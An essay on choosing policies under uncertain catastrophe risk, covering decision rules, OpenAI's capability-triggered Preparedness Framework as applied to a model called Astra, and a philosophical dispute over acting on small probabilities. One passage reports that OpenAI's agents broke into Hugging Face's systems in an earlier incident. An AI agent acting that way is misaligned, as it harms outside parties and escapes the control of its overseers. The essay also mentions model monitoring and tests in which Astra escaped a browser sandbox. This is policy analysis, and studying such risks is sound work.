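The moderate plan costs at most $12 billion more than the best plan for the same risk. That gap can reach $19.1 billion for the strict plan and $70 billion for doing nothing. A planner who wants to keep the gap small, whatever the risk turns out to be, would choose the moderate plan. A planner who wants to guard against the worst case would choose the strict plan, because its highest cost, $30 billion, is the lowest of the three.

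The moderate plan has the lowest expected cost at any risk between about 0.33% and 6%. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.38% and one who puts it at 3% could therefore agree on the plan without agreeing on the risk.

But somebody has to choose the range. If the planner adds a column for a risk of 30%, the moderate plan costs $122 billion and the strict one $50 billion. The strict plan is then the better choice under both rules. People who can't agree on a probability may also disagree about whether to include 30%.

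Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, is stricter than keeping the gap small. At a risk of 0.1%, the moderate plan costs $1.4 billion more than doing nothing, so it would fail unless it had other benefits worth at least that much. Better security for hospital computers might pass, since criminals already attack hospitals. A measure whose only benefit is to prevent an AI catastrophe can't pass, however cheap it is, so the standard in effect rejects any policy that isn't worthwhile at the lowest estimate of the risk, even if it is worthwhile at the higher ones.

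### Commitments that take effect when a system can do something

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if tests find that an AI model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI first published such a set of commitments, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework treats a model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

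On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" abilities at this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it could take actions. The rule required staff to judge what Astra could do, which they could test, without having to estimate the chance that it would cause a disaster.

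The precautions delayed work and used a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The trigger can't account for the whole delay, because the company had also paused some training for two weeks after an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

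OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. In one test, the model broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

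The rule worked well in one respect. OpenAI took precautions while it was unsure, then gathered evidence that resolved the question in 25 days. If the tests had come out the other way, OpenAI could have lifted many of the restrictions. A rule that required proof of danger before any precautions would have left the model under weaker controls for most of August.

OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but didn't say how much risk remained, so outsiders can't tell how strict that standard was. Such a trigger also works only for dangers someone has thought to test for.

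### Whether every rule hides a probability

Defenders of explicit estimates often argue that anyone who acts under uncertainty has already taken a view on the probability and would do better to state it. The break-even test supports part of this argument. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's restrictions cost $100 million and would have prevented $10 billion of damage. If the company was weighing expected costs and benefits, it acted as though the chance of that damage was at least 1%.

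That gives only a minimum. One employee might put the chance at 2% and another at 90%, and both would support the restrictions. They could also agree that the chance was above 1% without having a definite figure in mind.

The phrase "rule out" also implies an unstated threshold, since no test can reduce the chance to zero. When OpenAI judged its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be below the Critical level, it must have accepted some small chance of being wrong. If it stated how small, outsiders could check whether it applied the same standard to later models.

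Working out the probabilities that decisions imply can also show that the decisions are inconsistent. Suppose a government spends $10 million on a wall that would prevent $1 billion of damage in a particular flood, but refuses to spend $10 million on a dam that would prevent $100 billion of damage in the same flood. If costs and damage are all that matter, it is treating the chance of the flood as at least 1% in the first case and no more than 0.01% in the second. At least one of the decisions is wrong, whatever the true probability is.

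But not every rule implies a probability. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% would refuse Bet A if it were the only bet offered. They would also refuse Bet B if it were offered alone instead. A person with a single probability of rain would refuse Bet A only at 60% or more and Bet B only at 40% or less, so no single probability explains both refusals. Elga would call that a fault, while a defender of ranges can call it an acceptable consequence of admitting ignorance.

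Even when a rule implies a probability, people may not decide better by estimating it. OpenAI's staff can test whether a model builds a working attack, but they have no comparable way to test an estimate of how likely someone is to cause a disaster with it. A rule based on what the model can do relies on the judgement they are better placed to make.

### How small a chance is worth acting on

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks people who refuse to assign a probability in effect give the possibility no weight. OpenAI's restrictions are a counterexample, since the company paused work without publishing a probability. Chappell argues more convincingly that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

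David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the priority some effective altruists give to the far future, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The dispute concerns the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

The hypothesis matters because it affects how much future there is to save. If the risk is 20% in every century, people who survive this one can expect humanity to last about four more. If the risk falls ten-thousandfold after this century, they can expect about 50,000 more. Someone who gives the hypothesis only a 1% chance should expect 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 50,000, or about 504 centuries, nearly all of which come from the less likely possibility.

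Thorstad objects that nobody has justified the 1% figure. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far future can't be true together, so most must have very low probabilities. In his view, anyone who wants to give one of them a substantial probability needs to argue for it.

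He also warns against making the same move repeatedly. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 10⁻¹⁶. That is low enough to ignore even under the philosopher Bradley Monton's proposed cut-off of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is far lower than most others.

Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this might count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell says that to dismiss the hypothesis, Thorstad would have to show that its probability is negligible, since you have reason to insure your house even though it probably won't burn down.

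Chappell also denied that Thorstad's low estimate is the default others must argue against. He argued that people start with different views about what is plausible, and whoever wants to change someone's mind has to supply the argument. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. Another commenter, David Mathers, supported this by arguing that people generally want humanity to survive and may work to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

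Thorstad replied that his academic readers already understand how uncertainty affects expected value. He doesn't publish his own probability for the hypothesis because he doesn't think his arguments justify one, and he prefers to let readers decide how weak the case for it is.

Chappell is right that showing the hypothesis is unlikely doesn't show that it can be ignored. In the example above, it adds about as much expected future as the ordinary case when its probability is only about 1 in 12,500. But this argument doesn't establish whether the probability is above that level. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the figure is anywhere near 1%, 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻¹⁵. Those figures would lead to very different decisions, and no forecasting record could distinguish between them. Someone who writes "just 1%" may sound modest but is claiming to know that the chance is ten trillion times higher than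 10⁻¹⁵.

A funder can avoid much of this dispute by counting only people alive today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that minimum chance amounts to 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. A funder who could otherwise save a life for $5,000 should fund the AI work if the true chance is more than two and a half times that minimum. The funder still has to guess the chance, but the decision now depends on a factor of two and a half instead of a factor of trillions.
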